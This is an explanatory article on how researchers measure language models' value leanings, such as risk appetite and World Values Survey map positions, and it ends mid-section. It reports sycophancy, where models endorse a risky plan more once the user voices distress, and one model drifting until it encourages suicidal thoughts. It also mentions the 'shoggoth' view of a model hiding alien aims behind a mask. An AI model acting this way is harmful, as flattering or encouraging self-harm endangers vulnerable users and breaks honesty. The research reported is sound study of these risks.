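# What Language Models Favour Beyond Left and Right: Measuring Risk Appetite, Optimism, Trust, Individualism and Agreeableness

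## What a value leaning is and how researchers measure one in a model

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people use one as a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, and ask it many questions that have no settled answer, such as whether to lend money to a relative or how far to trust a politician's promise. Audits of the replies have mostly looked for a political slant to the left or right. Since 2022, researchers have also tried to measure other attitudes in models, including appetite for risk, trust, optimism and agreeableness, usually with tests that psychologists and economists designed for people.

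In *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) collected 508 risky personal dilemmas from 254 participants and showed each participant replies from two models. One participant was considering an entirely new career but feared wasting money and time, with consequences for a spouse as well. One reply favoured pursuing the new career without hesitation, while the other advised against committing yet and proposed a controlled experiment. Neither reply touches on party politics or gets a fact wrong. Across the dilemmas, participants labelled the reply from xAI's Grok 4.20 as the riskier one about four times as often as the reply from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

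A value leaning is a model's consistent tendency to favour one value or attitude over another where no answer is simply correct. It differs from a factual error, such as calculating the average value of a 75% chance of $10 as $6.50 instead of $7.50. A model can reasonably recommend a certain $6 over that gamble, because sensible people differ on how much they would pay for certainty.

The line between a value leaning and bad advice is not always this clear. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) describes a test in which users announce, for example, that they will quit their job to write full time, with earnings of about $75 a month and six months of savings. The researchers hold that caution is objectively warranted there, so they count encouragement as bad advice rather than a preference for boldness.

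The same experiment shows why the definition needs the word "consistent", because one bold reply is weak evidence that a model is bold in general. Across six commercial models, endorsement of the user's plan averaged 12.2 on a scale of 0 to 100 when the user stated only the facts in a single message. It averaged 18.6 in a longer conversation without emotion, a rise too small to rule out chance, and 31.5 when the user also expressed distress in the longer conversation. Much of the encouragement in that last condition may therefore be sycophancy, or changing an answer to agree with the user. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) likewise reports that nudges from users easily swayed Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat towards more decisive advice.

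A value leaning also differs from a partisan lean, though the two can be correlated. Fish and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' choices between economic efficiency and equality predicted their political slant. But whether to leave a secure job has little to do with party politics, and a left–right score gives little idea of what a model will say about it.

### Borrowing tests made for people

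Several groups independently began this work in 2022. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, put questions from two international surveys to three multilingual models in 13 languages. One of the surveys was the World Values Survey, the source of the Inglehart–Welzel map of societies. The models' answers differed between languages, but the differences only weakly matched the survey results for the corresponding countries. Later that year, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a 60-item personality inventory and the Human Values Scale, 21 short portraits based on Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. Another 2022 study tested GPT-3 for the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-3 scored above the human average on all three, according to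 figures reproduced in *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024).

Human psychometric tests, which are standard questionnaires for a trait or attitude, appeal to researchers because they come with known scoring rules, a theory behind them and human results for comparison. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) add in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* that a short test could replace expensive benchmarks if it predicted behaviour. Miotto and colleagues also hoped that social scientists might one day use language models as a rough model of human verbal behaviour early in a project. But psychologists validated these questionnaires for measuring differences between people. *On the Psychology of GPT-4* objects that nobody designed them to measure differences between models, and this objection still applies to most of the tests in use.

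### How a questionnaire becomes a score

Researchers first decide how to word each item. Miotto and colleagues kept the original statements as far as they could. One portrait on the Human Values Scale describes people for whom being rich is important, and the model rates how much it resembles them from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"). The original portraits use "he" or "she" to match the respondent, but the researchers used "they" to avoid suggesting a gender to GPT-3. Because small wording choices like this can matter, *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) presents each decision, such as quitting a part-time job to prepare for an exam, in three versions: one neutral, one that stresses gains and one that stresses losses.

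The next element is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Chatbots often reply to personal questions by pointing out that they are software, so Fish and colleagues told each model to answer according to its own personal preferences and added, "The question is subjective; there is no right or wrong answer." They then asked how likely the model would be to do something if it were in a given situation. GPT-5.6 Terra still replied that it has no preferences and cannot take classes, but it rated a skydiving class 3 out of 7. It gave a rating because the researchers pressed for one, and few users talk to a chatbot this way.

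The researcher also fixes the answer format. A Likert item is a statement that the respondent rates on a fixed scale, for example from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). In a forced choice, the respondent must pick one of two statements or indicate which one they lean towards. Some formats combine several kinds of answer. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* requires a recommendation of yes, no or uncertain, ratings from 1 to 5 for risk, actionability and confidence, and a brief explanation, all in a fixed template that software can read. Strict formats reduce refusals, which is why Jung and colleagues use them for items on sexism and racism. They also prevent the model from answering "it depends", as a chatbot might well do in ordinary use.

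There are two ways to read off the answer. A model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and software then draws one. A researcher can let the model write and take the number from the text, or skip the writing and inspect the probabilities. Arora and colleagues did the latter. They rewrote a survey question as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___" and compared two ways of filling the blank:

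score = log P(important) − log P(unimportant)

If a model gives "important" a probability of 0.06 and "unimportant" 0.02, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means the two words are equally likely. The method needs no repeated sampling and works even if the model would decline to answer, but it captures only the first word of a reply, and the rest might say something different. Jung and colleagues used the written text instead, because earlier work on multiple-choice questions had found text answers more reliable than first-token probabilities.

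A model's written answers can vary each time it is asked the same question, so researchers repeat each item. Miotto and colleagues requested 100 answers per item at each of ten settings of the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and added an eleventh setting with no randomness. GPT-3 gave its age as 33 without randomness, but its answers ranged from 13 to 75 at the highest setting. Its score for the value of power, on a six-point scale, fell from 6.0 at a temperature of 0.1 to 4.57 at 1.0. More recent studies use fewer repetitions. Jung and colleagues use five, and Fish and colleagues usually use ten. When an item is a choice between gambles, Fish and colleagues also swap the order of the two options half the time.

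The last step is to calculate a score from the answers. Many questionnaires mix statements for a trait with statements against it, so that a respondent who agrees with everything does not get a high score. The researcher reverse-scores the statements against the trait, so that on a scale from 1 to 7 an answer *x* becomes 8 − *x*. The score is normally the average of all the items.

Suppose a researcher writes four statements about risk and collects five answers to each from one model.

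| Statement | Five answers | Average | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| I would give up a secure salary to start a business. | 5, 5, 4, 5, 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| I enjoy plans whose outcome I cannot foresee. | 4, 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| I prefer a safe plan to an exciting one. (reversed) | 5, 6, 5, 5, 6 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| I would rather keep what I have than gamble for more. (reversed) | 6, 6, 5, 6, 6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

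The model's overall score is (5.0 + 4.6 + 2.6 + 2.2) / 4 = 3.6, slightly on the cautious side of the midpoint of 4. Without the reversal, the score would have been 5.2, and the model would have looked bold. The score alone doesn't show that the model agreed, on average, with all four statements in the table, even though two of them say roughly the opposite of the other two. Its 3.6 could therefore reflect either mild caution or a habit of agreeing.

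GPT-3's results in 2022 raise the same doubt. It scored higher than the worldwide human sample on all ten values, including ones that Schwartz's theory treats as opposites, such as benevolence (5.95 against 4.96) and power (5.34 against 4.03). On the original scale, low numbers meant "like me", so a habit of choosing the options at the top of the list would have produced much the same profile as strongly holding all ten values.

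### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating or rewording it gives the same result. If the invented model in the table scores 3.6 again after a researcher rephrases the statements, its score is reliable. Fish and colleagues check this for surveys by rescaling the answers to run from 0 to 1, measuring the spread (standard deviation) of a model's repeated answers to each item, and averaging over the items. They discard a model if this average exceeds 0.12. The model in the table averages about 0.08, so it would pass. Jung and colleagues use a harder test. They rephrase the items, reverse the order of the answer options or swap a colon for a question mark, and count how many answers stay the same.

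A test is valid if it measures what it is said to measure, and consistent answers don't guarantee that. If the four statements only measure a readiness to agree, the score of 3.6 is reliable but tells us nothing about risk. A related problem is that people may give whichever answer makes the best impression, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. Models may also have been trained on both the test items and the literature on how to score them, since Fish and colleagues consider it almost certain that standard questionnaires are in the training data.

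Two narrower kinds of validity matter most for chatbots. A test has predictive validity if its score predicts behaviour outside the test. A risk questionnaire would have it if models with higher scores told more users to quit their jobs. A test has ecological validity to the extent that it resembles the situations in which people use the model. Giving a model a real person's account of a career dilemma has more ecological validity than asking it to rate skydiving, since it has no body. Jung and colleagues use the term differently, to mean the match between test scores and behaviour in realistic tasks, for instance between a model's answers to a sexism questionnaire and the wording of the reference letters it writes for men and women.

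A clumsy, artificial questionnaire may still predict a model's advice well. Researchers can't tell whether it does by reading the items, so they have to measure the advice as well.

### Scoring free text by comparison

Advice does not arrive as a number from 1 to 7. A judge can nevertheless compare two replies to the same dilemma and say which is the riskier, and a judge usually finds this easier than rating a single reply on an absolute scale. Fish and colleagues use another language model as the judge and turn its verdicts into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that converts many pairwise comparisons into one score for each item. If two models have the scores *a* and *b*, the usual form of the formula gives the probability that the first wins a comparison as

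P(first wins) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here, a model "wins" a comparison when it gives the riskier advice. Two models with equal scores each win half the time. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring model wins about 73% of comparisons, since 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731. A gap of 2 raises this to about 88%. A computer finds the scores by searching for the set that makes the observed verdicts most probable.

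The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing, and researchers commonly set the average to zero. A model at zero therefore gives advice of average riskiness for that group of models, but the group as a whole may be timid or reckless. To compare models with human advisers, Fish and colleagues had to fit all the scores again with both groups in one pool. The formula also assumes a single scale. If one model looks riskier than a second, the second riskier than a third, and the third riskier than the first, no set of scores can represent all three results.

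### Who is answering?

Questionnaires for people are designed for one person to fill in. When a language model answers one, the respondent could be the trained network, the character the network presents to users, or just one sample of text.

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can only continue the text it receives, such as a news report or an argument on a web forum. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant with a particular character by reinforcing the replies its developers want in conversations with users. A model's persona is the character it speaks as, which may be the default assistant or a role set by instructions. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), researchers gave GPT-3 the age, income, ethnicity, gender and political party of 2,107 real survey participants, one at a time, so that the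 same model simulated 2,107 respondents.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, three researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that the default assistant is also a character. In their view, a base model has learned to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". Users then interact with something like a character in a story that the network is writing. If they are right, a questionnaire with no role instructions measures the Assistant, and it makes sense to ask about this character's attitudes even if the network itself has none.

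However, in one of their own experiments, a preference that came from post-training shaped text in which the Assistant character was not speaking. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. On heads, the user would ask for help with a harmless probability problem, and on tails, for a program to poison a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's message, it wrote "heads" with a probability of 88% and "tails" with 1%. Over many versions of the experiment, the underlying base model typically gave each side about 50%.

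Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and they describe alternatives. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters have aims. An intermediate view is that a simple router picks whichever persona worked best in training. Which view is right matters for measurement, because a score that describes only a mask could fail in the unusual situations where a prediction would be most useful.

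The LessWrong essay *role playing vs self modelling* raises a different objection. It denies that the Assistant is just one role among many. A model playing John F. Kennedy would soon run into evidence against that role, such as its own command of every common programming language, whereas a model that takes itself for an AI assistant finds that users and software tools treat it as one. Training should therefore push the model towards an accurate picture of itself. The essay grants that many traits remain arbitrary and that developers can choose them. Boldness and optimism look like such traits, since a model that sees itself as a cautious assistant would meet little evidence that it is wrong. The two views may therefore disagree less about value leanings than they seem to.

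Even a model's usual character can change during a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B as it talks with a simulated user in distress, and finds that the model drifts further from its default Assistant character with each turn until it encourages suicidal thoughts. A questionnaire given in a fresh conversation would not detect this drift. A perfectly fixed character is not obviously desirable either. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) point out that a skilled adviser comforts a person in crisis but challenges one in denial, so a single average score may not describe the advice a model gives to either person.

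In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Most questionnaire studies open a new conversation for every item so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. On Chalmers's view, a 21-item questionnaire given this way would have 21 respondents rather than one.

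The practice creates a statistical problem whichever view is correct. Miotto and colleagues found that GPT-3's scores on the different values were only weakly correlated, much less than in people. But the thirtieth answer to one item had no connection to the thirtieth answer to the next, so there was little reason to expect a correlation at any one temperature. Jung and colleagues treat each model as a single individual and leave out Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of how strongly a test's items correlate with one another. They omit it because it requires a sample of separate respondents, and nobody has established what such a sample would be for a language model.

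## Where models fall on the World Values Survey map

The World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to place societies on a chart with two axes, the Inglehart–Welzel map. Several teams have since asked language models the same questions to see which countries the models resemble. Neither axis is meant to measure left–right politics, but two of the ten questions concern abortion and homosexuality, so a model's position on the map may partly reflect its politics.

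### Ten questions and two axes

The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put personal choice first. Five survey questions define each axis, and *Individualism, Autonomy and Self-Expression* (Inglehart and Oyserman, 2004) lists the five for the horizontal one.

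| Question, shortened | Axis | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| How happy are you? | Self-expression | Very happy |
| Can most people be trusted? | Self-expression | Yes |
| Have you signed a petition? | Self-expression | Yes |
| How justifiable is homosexuality? | Self-expression | Always |
| Which two aims matter most for the country: order, more say for people, stable prices or free speech? | Self-expression | More say and free speech |
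| How important is God in your life? | Secular-rational | Not at all |
| How justifiable is abortion? | Secular-rational | Always |
| How proud are you of your nationality? | Secular-rational | Not at all |
| Would greater respect for authority be good or bad? | Secular-rational | Bad |
| Which of eleven qualities should children learn at home? | Secular-rational | Independence and determination, not obedience and religious faith |

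Principal component analysis turns the ten answers into two coordinates. The researcher first puts the answers on a common scale by subtracting each question's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If the average rating for homosexuality were 4 and the standard deviation 3, a rating of 10 would become (10 − 4) / 3 = 2. The first principal component, PC1, is the weighted sum of the standardised answers that varies most from person to person. The second, PC2, captures as much as possible of the remaining variation and is uncorrelated with the first. Finally, varimax rotation turns the two axes until each question depends, as far as possible, on only one of them.

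Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 survey responses. They rescaled the components with the survey association's formulas:

self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

secular-rational = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores. Five countries lacked valid answers to at least one question, which left 107. To place a model, the researchers standardise its answers with the human averages and apply the human weights, so the models do not affect the map. The two components retain only 39% of the variation between individual respondents, so two people at the same point can disagree on many questions.

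### What a high self-expression score means

A person with a high score is happy, trusts strangers, has signed a petition, accepts homosexuality and cares more about free speech than about rising prices. The World Values Survey describes the axis more broadly, as showing how independent people are from family obligations when they plan their lives. None of the five questions is about family obligations, so this reading relies on other attitudes that correlate with the axis across countries. For instance, Inglehart and Oyserman report a correlation of 0.86 between the survival end of the axis and the belief that men make better political leaders.

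The self-expression axis overlaps considerably with individualism. Inglehart and Oyserman compared countries' self-expression scores with the psychologist Geert Hofstede's individualism scores and Schwartz's autonomy scores. The correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.70, and a single underlying factor accounted for 78% of the differences between countries on the three measures. Still, the average correlation of 0.66 means that one measure explains only about 44% of the variation in another. Hofstede's definition of individualism includes putting rights above duties and basing one's identity on personal accomplishments, which the map's questions don't cover.

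These correlations also hold between national averages, not between individuals, and they may not hold between models. A model that rates homosexuality as always justifiable might still advise a user to give up a job abroad to care for a parent.

### Where the models land

Tao and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, released between May 2020 and May 2024. Newer models have since replaced all five. The tested models' values most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 from Finland on the map and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, and GPT-4 to Australia. All five leaned towards self-expression by similar amounts, but they differed more on the vertical axis, with no trend over time.

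The instructions make these positions harder to interpret. A chatbot has no nationality to be proud of, so the researchers told each model, "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." For all the models except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten variants of this sentence, with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen". But by the survey's formulas, someone who gave the average answer to every question would land at 0.38 on the horizontal axis and −0.01 on the vertical one, well short of Finland. The models may have been wrong about the average human being, or they may have given the answers that suit their usual assistant character, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

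The Economist gave the survey to 25 frontier models for a briefing in June 2026. The blog post *More biases of AI models* (Why Evolution Is True, 2026) quotes the article at length and describes its charts. Most of the models fall in the secular, self-expressive quarter of the map, as do most Western democracies, but the models are generally further from its centre than those countries.

The investor Tunguz (2026) points out in *AI Worldviews* that the models are also far apart from one another. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash are close together, furthest towards self-expression. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 are almost in the same place, yet DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, lie at opposite ends of the vertical axis. Grok, the main exception to the overall pattern, scores high on self-expression, but Why Evolution Is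 True describes it as more traditional than nearly all countries. As with the older GPT models, most models lean towards self-expression but their vertical positions vary, although some of that variation may be noise.

In a third study, *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) gave 55 items from the survey to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and compared its answers with those of 90 countries. Pourdavood calculated the map position from whichever of the 55 items relate to each axis, so the scores are not comparable with Tao and colleagues' distances. Claude scored 1.881 on self-expression, higher than every country and just above Denmark's 1.869. Its secular score was a moderate 0.438, close to Germany's 0.405.

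The United States ranked 14th of 89 countries in similarity to Claude, so calling these values American would be too simple. The correlation across the items was 0.77 for the United States, compared with 0.86 for Germany and 0.28 for Libya. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) reports a study by the Toronto company Transformer Lab in which leading models resembled Canadian public opinion more closely than American opinion.

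### One respondent among national averages

Pourdavood found that Claude's answers fell outside the range of the 90 national averages on 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers. For example, Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. It rated the death penalty 1, while the lowest national average was 1.67.

Comparing Claude with national averages exaggerates how unusual it is. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs on 40 of the 47 items, whereas a national average combines thousands of people who disagree and reaches the end of a scale only if everyone chooses it. For example, answers about having drug addicts as neighbours are scored 1 if the respondent objects and 2 if not. Claude chose 2, and the highest national average was 1.64, which means 64% of people in that country gave the same answer as Claude. Similarly, an average of 9.02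 for homosexuality is possible only if at least half the respondents chose 9 or 10.

Taken one at a time, Claude's answers are common in some countries. A fairer test would count how many individual respondents share the whole set. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may inflate the result, and also chose the 55 items because countries disagree about them most. A few gaps are too wide to explain this way. On a scale where low numbers mean support for more equal incomes, Claude's average was 2.0 out of 10, while the lowest national average was 4.37.

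Claude's secular score is less certain than its self-expression score because many of its refusals concerned God, heaven and hell, and religion is central to the vertical axis. Claude declined to answer 15% of the time when told to choose the option that best represented its view, and 44% of the time without that instruction. The instruction mostly affected whether Claude answered, since its ratings on the 33 items it answered under both conditions were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.98.

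Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found similar trouble in three small open models. When they questioned the models directly, 40% of Qwen's answers were a noncommittal 5 or 6 out of 10. Llama refused 10% of the questions when told to answer as a person from a given country, and 30% when the researchers added a detailed profile of that country's values. The researchers therefore wrote scenarios with two options, "A" and "B", and measured the probability the model assigned to each. In one scenario, the model decides whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, instead of rating the importance of religion.

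With this method, all three models moved further towards the secular and self-expressive ends, so evasive answers may have hidden part of their lean. The scenario results also call for some caution. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both the survey questions and the matching scenarios, their two sets of answers showed statistically reliable agreement on only six of the ten topics.

### From ratings to advice

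Pourdavood also rewrote each of the 55 items as a request for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do now that their 19-year-old son has come out as gay. The grandparents want the parent to condemn it, while the parent's wife wants to support the son. A second copy of Claude Sonnet 4 rated the position each reply implied on the original survey scale. A human coder also rated 40 of the replies, and those ratings differed from the model's by 0.18 points on average.

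Claude's advice leaned in the same direction as its ratings, but how strongly depended on the topic. In 61% of 715 replies, Claude presented several views and leaned towards one. It gave a clear recommendation in 30%, weighed the views equally in 5%, and left the decision to the user's own culture or values in under 4%. Clear recommendations made up 80% of the replies about gender and family, but only 13% of those about matters such as abortion, euthanasia and divorce. This difference hardly shows in the survey ratings. Claude went to the end of the scale for both women's equal rights and sex before marriage, although its advice is much more direct about gender than about sexual morality.

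Pourdavood's study gives better evidence about behaviour than a questionnaire does, but it has some gaps. It reports no item-by-item correlation between the ratings and the advice, so it doesn't show how well one predicts the other. The same model also gave the advice and judged it, and it never scored a reply above 9 out of 10. Tao and colleagues did not test advice. They note that people's survey answers correlate with their behaviour, but warn against assuming the same of language models.

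### Chinese models and users from other countries

If models took on the values of the country that made them, Chinese models should resemble Chinese people. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models. Its main survey was a set of 19 World Values Survey items on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism are justifiable, which 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people had answered. It also used a 36-item questionnaire about moral values, but not the map's ten questions. Each model answered each survey 20 times per condition, in English and in Chinese.

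To compare a model with a person, the researchers standardised each one's ratings and calculated their cosine similarity, which is equivalent here to a correlation. A score of 1 means that the two put the 19 actions in the same order with the same relative spacing, even if one gives higher ratings throughout. On both surveys, every model resembled the American participants more than the Chinese ones, excluding five models that could not be scored because they consistently refused some questions. On the World Values Survey items, the difference in similarity averaged about 0.30 and was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. The evidence from the moral questionnaire is weaker because even the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people.

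Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was a Chinese national, narrowed the gap only slightly. Tao and colleagues had more success when they told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. Its average distance from that country fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But the instruction increased the distance for 29% of countries. GPT-4o's distance from Finland, for example, rose from 0.20 when it answered as an "average human being" to 2.43 when it answered as a Finn.

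Pourdavood instead began each request for advice with a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. Claude's position stayed the same in three-quarters of the comparisons. When it did change, it moved towards the country's actual values 60% of the time. This doesn't contradict Tao and colleagues' results, because they asked the model to play a Jordanian, while Pourdavood only told Claude where the user lived. We can learn little about the advice a model will give users in Jordan from how well it plays a Jordanian.

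A user in Bangladesh who asks about family obligations therefore gets much the same advice as one in Sweden. Pourdavood notes that a universalist could welcome this, because everyone gets advice based on the same principles. The opposing view is that the advice overlooks laws and social pressures the user has to live with.

### Why models lean towards self-expression

One explanation is the text that models learn from. Tunguz puts the English share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training, at 46%. The clearest evidence that text matters is Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. When The Economist tested it, Talkie rated God as extremely important and described itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain". Its answers also supported law and order more strongly than those of any of the frontier models. Talkie's answers were traditional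 even though they suggest that it, too, learned largely from English text. The attitudes in the text must therefore matter more than the language, and attitudes to homosexuality and religion have changed enormously since 1931.

The Economist also cites work by Hannah Waight and colleagues, who put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured the government, compared with the answers in English. This comparison has the advantage of holding the model constant. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026) likewise found that early GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet extensively fine-tuned, could overwrite or reverse the values in a text in culturally predictable ways.

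Training text alone can't easily explain why DeepSeek R1 and V4 Flash are so far apart, or why Grok is so traditional. Tunguz attributes such differences to post-training. Tao and colleagues suspect that post-training also explains why GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI trained with human feedback, gave considerably more secular answers than GPT-3, which was trained without it. But they found that GPT-3 leaned towards self-expression too. Post-training may therefore explain more of the differences in how secular the models are than of their lean towards self-expression.

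This conclusion is tentative because developers change many things between models and publish few of those changes. The version of GPT-3 in the study had also received some training to follow instructions. A cleaner test would put the ten questions to a base model and then to the assistant made from it, but Tao and colleagues, Haslett and colleagues, and Pourdavood all tested models that developers had already tuned.

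Chinese models may also have learned their values from American ones. Haslett and colleagues mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on the output of GPT models, and reports that a DeepSeek model called itself GPT-4. This would fit with GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 being close together on The Economist's map. But as Haslett and colleagues say, it doesn't explain why the American models had those values in the first place.

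Pourdavood proposes a more specific cause for Claude's position. Anthropic trains Claude with a "constitution", a set of written principles that draws partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under one principle, the model should choose the least discriminatory response. This rule sets no limit, so a model that follows it consistently should end up at the extreme of a tolerance scale. Human feedback should instead move a model towards the typical opinion of the people who give it. As evidence, Pourdavood found that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost the same answers as Sonnet, with a correlation of 0.96.

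The theory predicts this agreement, but two models from one company would also agree if they shared training text or human raters. Pourdavood tested no models from other developers and accepts that the study can't isolate the constitution's effect. The Economist's results are evidence against a large effect, because the two models furthest towards self-expression came from Google and Alibaba, so a model can reach the edge of the map without Claude's constitution.

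### How much of the map is left and right

Each axis includes one question that sharply divides the American left and right. A model that is socially liberal in American terms will rate both homosexuality and abortion as justifiable. The first answer moves it toward the right side of the map, and the second moves it up. Part of the models' typical position therefore reflects views that a political audit would also find. Because each coordinate is a weighted sum, researchers could remove these two questions and recalculate the positions, but neither Tao and colleagues nor Pourdavood reports doing so.

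Haslett and colleagues similarly removed one of their 19 questions at a time and measured how far the models' greater similarity to Americans shrank. Without the homosexuality question, it fell by about a tenth, from 0.278 to 0.250. Removing the question on parents beating children had nearly as large an effect, followed by the questions on casual sex and on claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Removing the abortion question made much less difference. So the similarity to Americans doesn't depend on the two most partisan topics, although some of the other questions are also political.

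The self-expression axis does not measure economic leftism. Inglehart and Oyserman found that, across countries, the survival end correlates with support for state ownership of business (0.54) and with the belief that government should provide for everyone (0.69). Claude strongly prefers equal incomes, which its very high self-expression score would not have predicted.

Grok provides the best evidence that the vertical axis measures something beyond American social politics, because it stands out as traditional on the map but not in a poll of American voters. The Economist also gave its models questions from that poll, and most came out left of centre. Grok was nearer the centre on economics but as liberal as the others on social issues, where only DeepSeek V3.2 was conservative. Grok's position on the map probably reflects its answers on God, national pride, authority or the upbringing of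 children more than those on sexual morality.

Of the remaining questions, those on happiness, trust and petitions have the least to do with party politics. The happiness and petition questions make little sense for a language model, which has to invent its answers because it has no life to be happy with and has never signed a petition. The trust question is more useful, even though its correlation with the self-expression axis, 0.56, is the weakest of the five. Users ask chatbots whether to rely on a stranger's promise, and parents ask them how much obedience to expect from a child. Researchers can compare a model's survey answers on trust and child-rearing with the advice it gives in those conversations.

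## How much of a model's map position is noise

Training may explain the wide gap between DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on The Economist's map, but so might chance or the exact wording of the instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured how far such details move a model. They asked twelve other models the same ten questions that Tao and colleagues used, and compared the results with 88 countries.

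### Thirty prompts and ten seeds

Three of the twelve models are commercial: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other nine are small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They include three Qwen models from China and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained for Arabic speakers.

Nguyen and Ahmad asked each model every question under 30 system prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", with three tones. The neutral tone copies Tao and colleagues' instruction. The friendly tone adds phrases like "We'd love to hear what you think". The tone they call combative is only brisk, with instructions such as "Answer the following survey question directly and decisively." They also repeated one neutral prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that start the software's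 random draws, to see how much the answers vary by chance.

They then calculated a ratio for every pair of a model and a question:

noise-to-signal ratio = (seed spread + prompt spread) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation on the question's own scale. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.3 between seeds and by 0.9 between prompts, while the average answers of different models vary by 1.0. The ratio of noise to the spread between models is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2. A ratio above 1.0 means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models, so a single answer can't reliably distinguish that model from the group's average.

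The ratio exceeded 1.0 for 49 of 117 pairs (42%). The table gives each model's position under the neutral prompts and the number of questions on which it exceeded the threshold.

| Model | Self-expression | Secular-rational | Questions above 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
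| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | no position | no position | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | no position | no position | 4 of 9 |

The worst ratio is 5.56, for AceGPT-7B on abortion. The model gave usable answers to only 9 of the 30 prompts and in only 5 of the 10 repeats, and those answers varied by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. The high ratio reflects this model's erratic answers more than a general problem with the survey.

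Tone alone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 map units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the table. Qwen2.5-3B never moved by more than 0.11. On average, the friendly and combative tones both moved the models further towards the secular and self-expressive ends. Tao and colleagues' ten wordings were all neutral in tone, so averaging over them does not remove this effect.

### What a high ratio means

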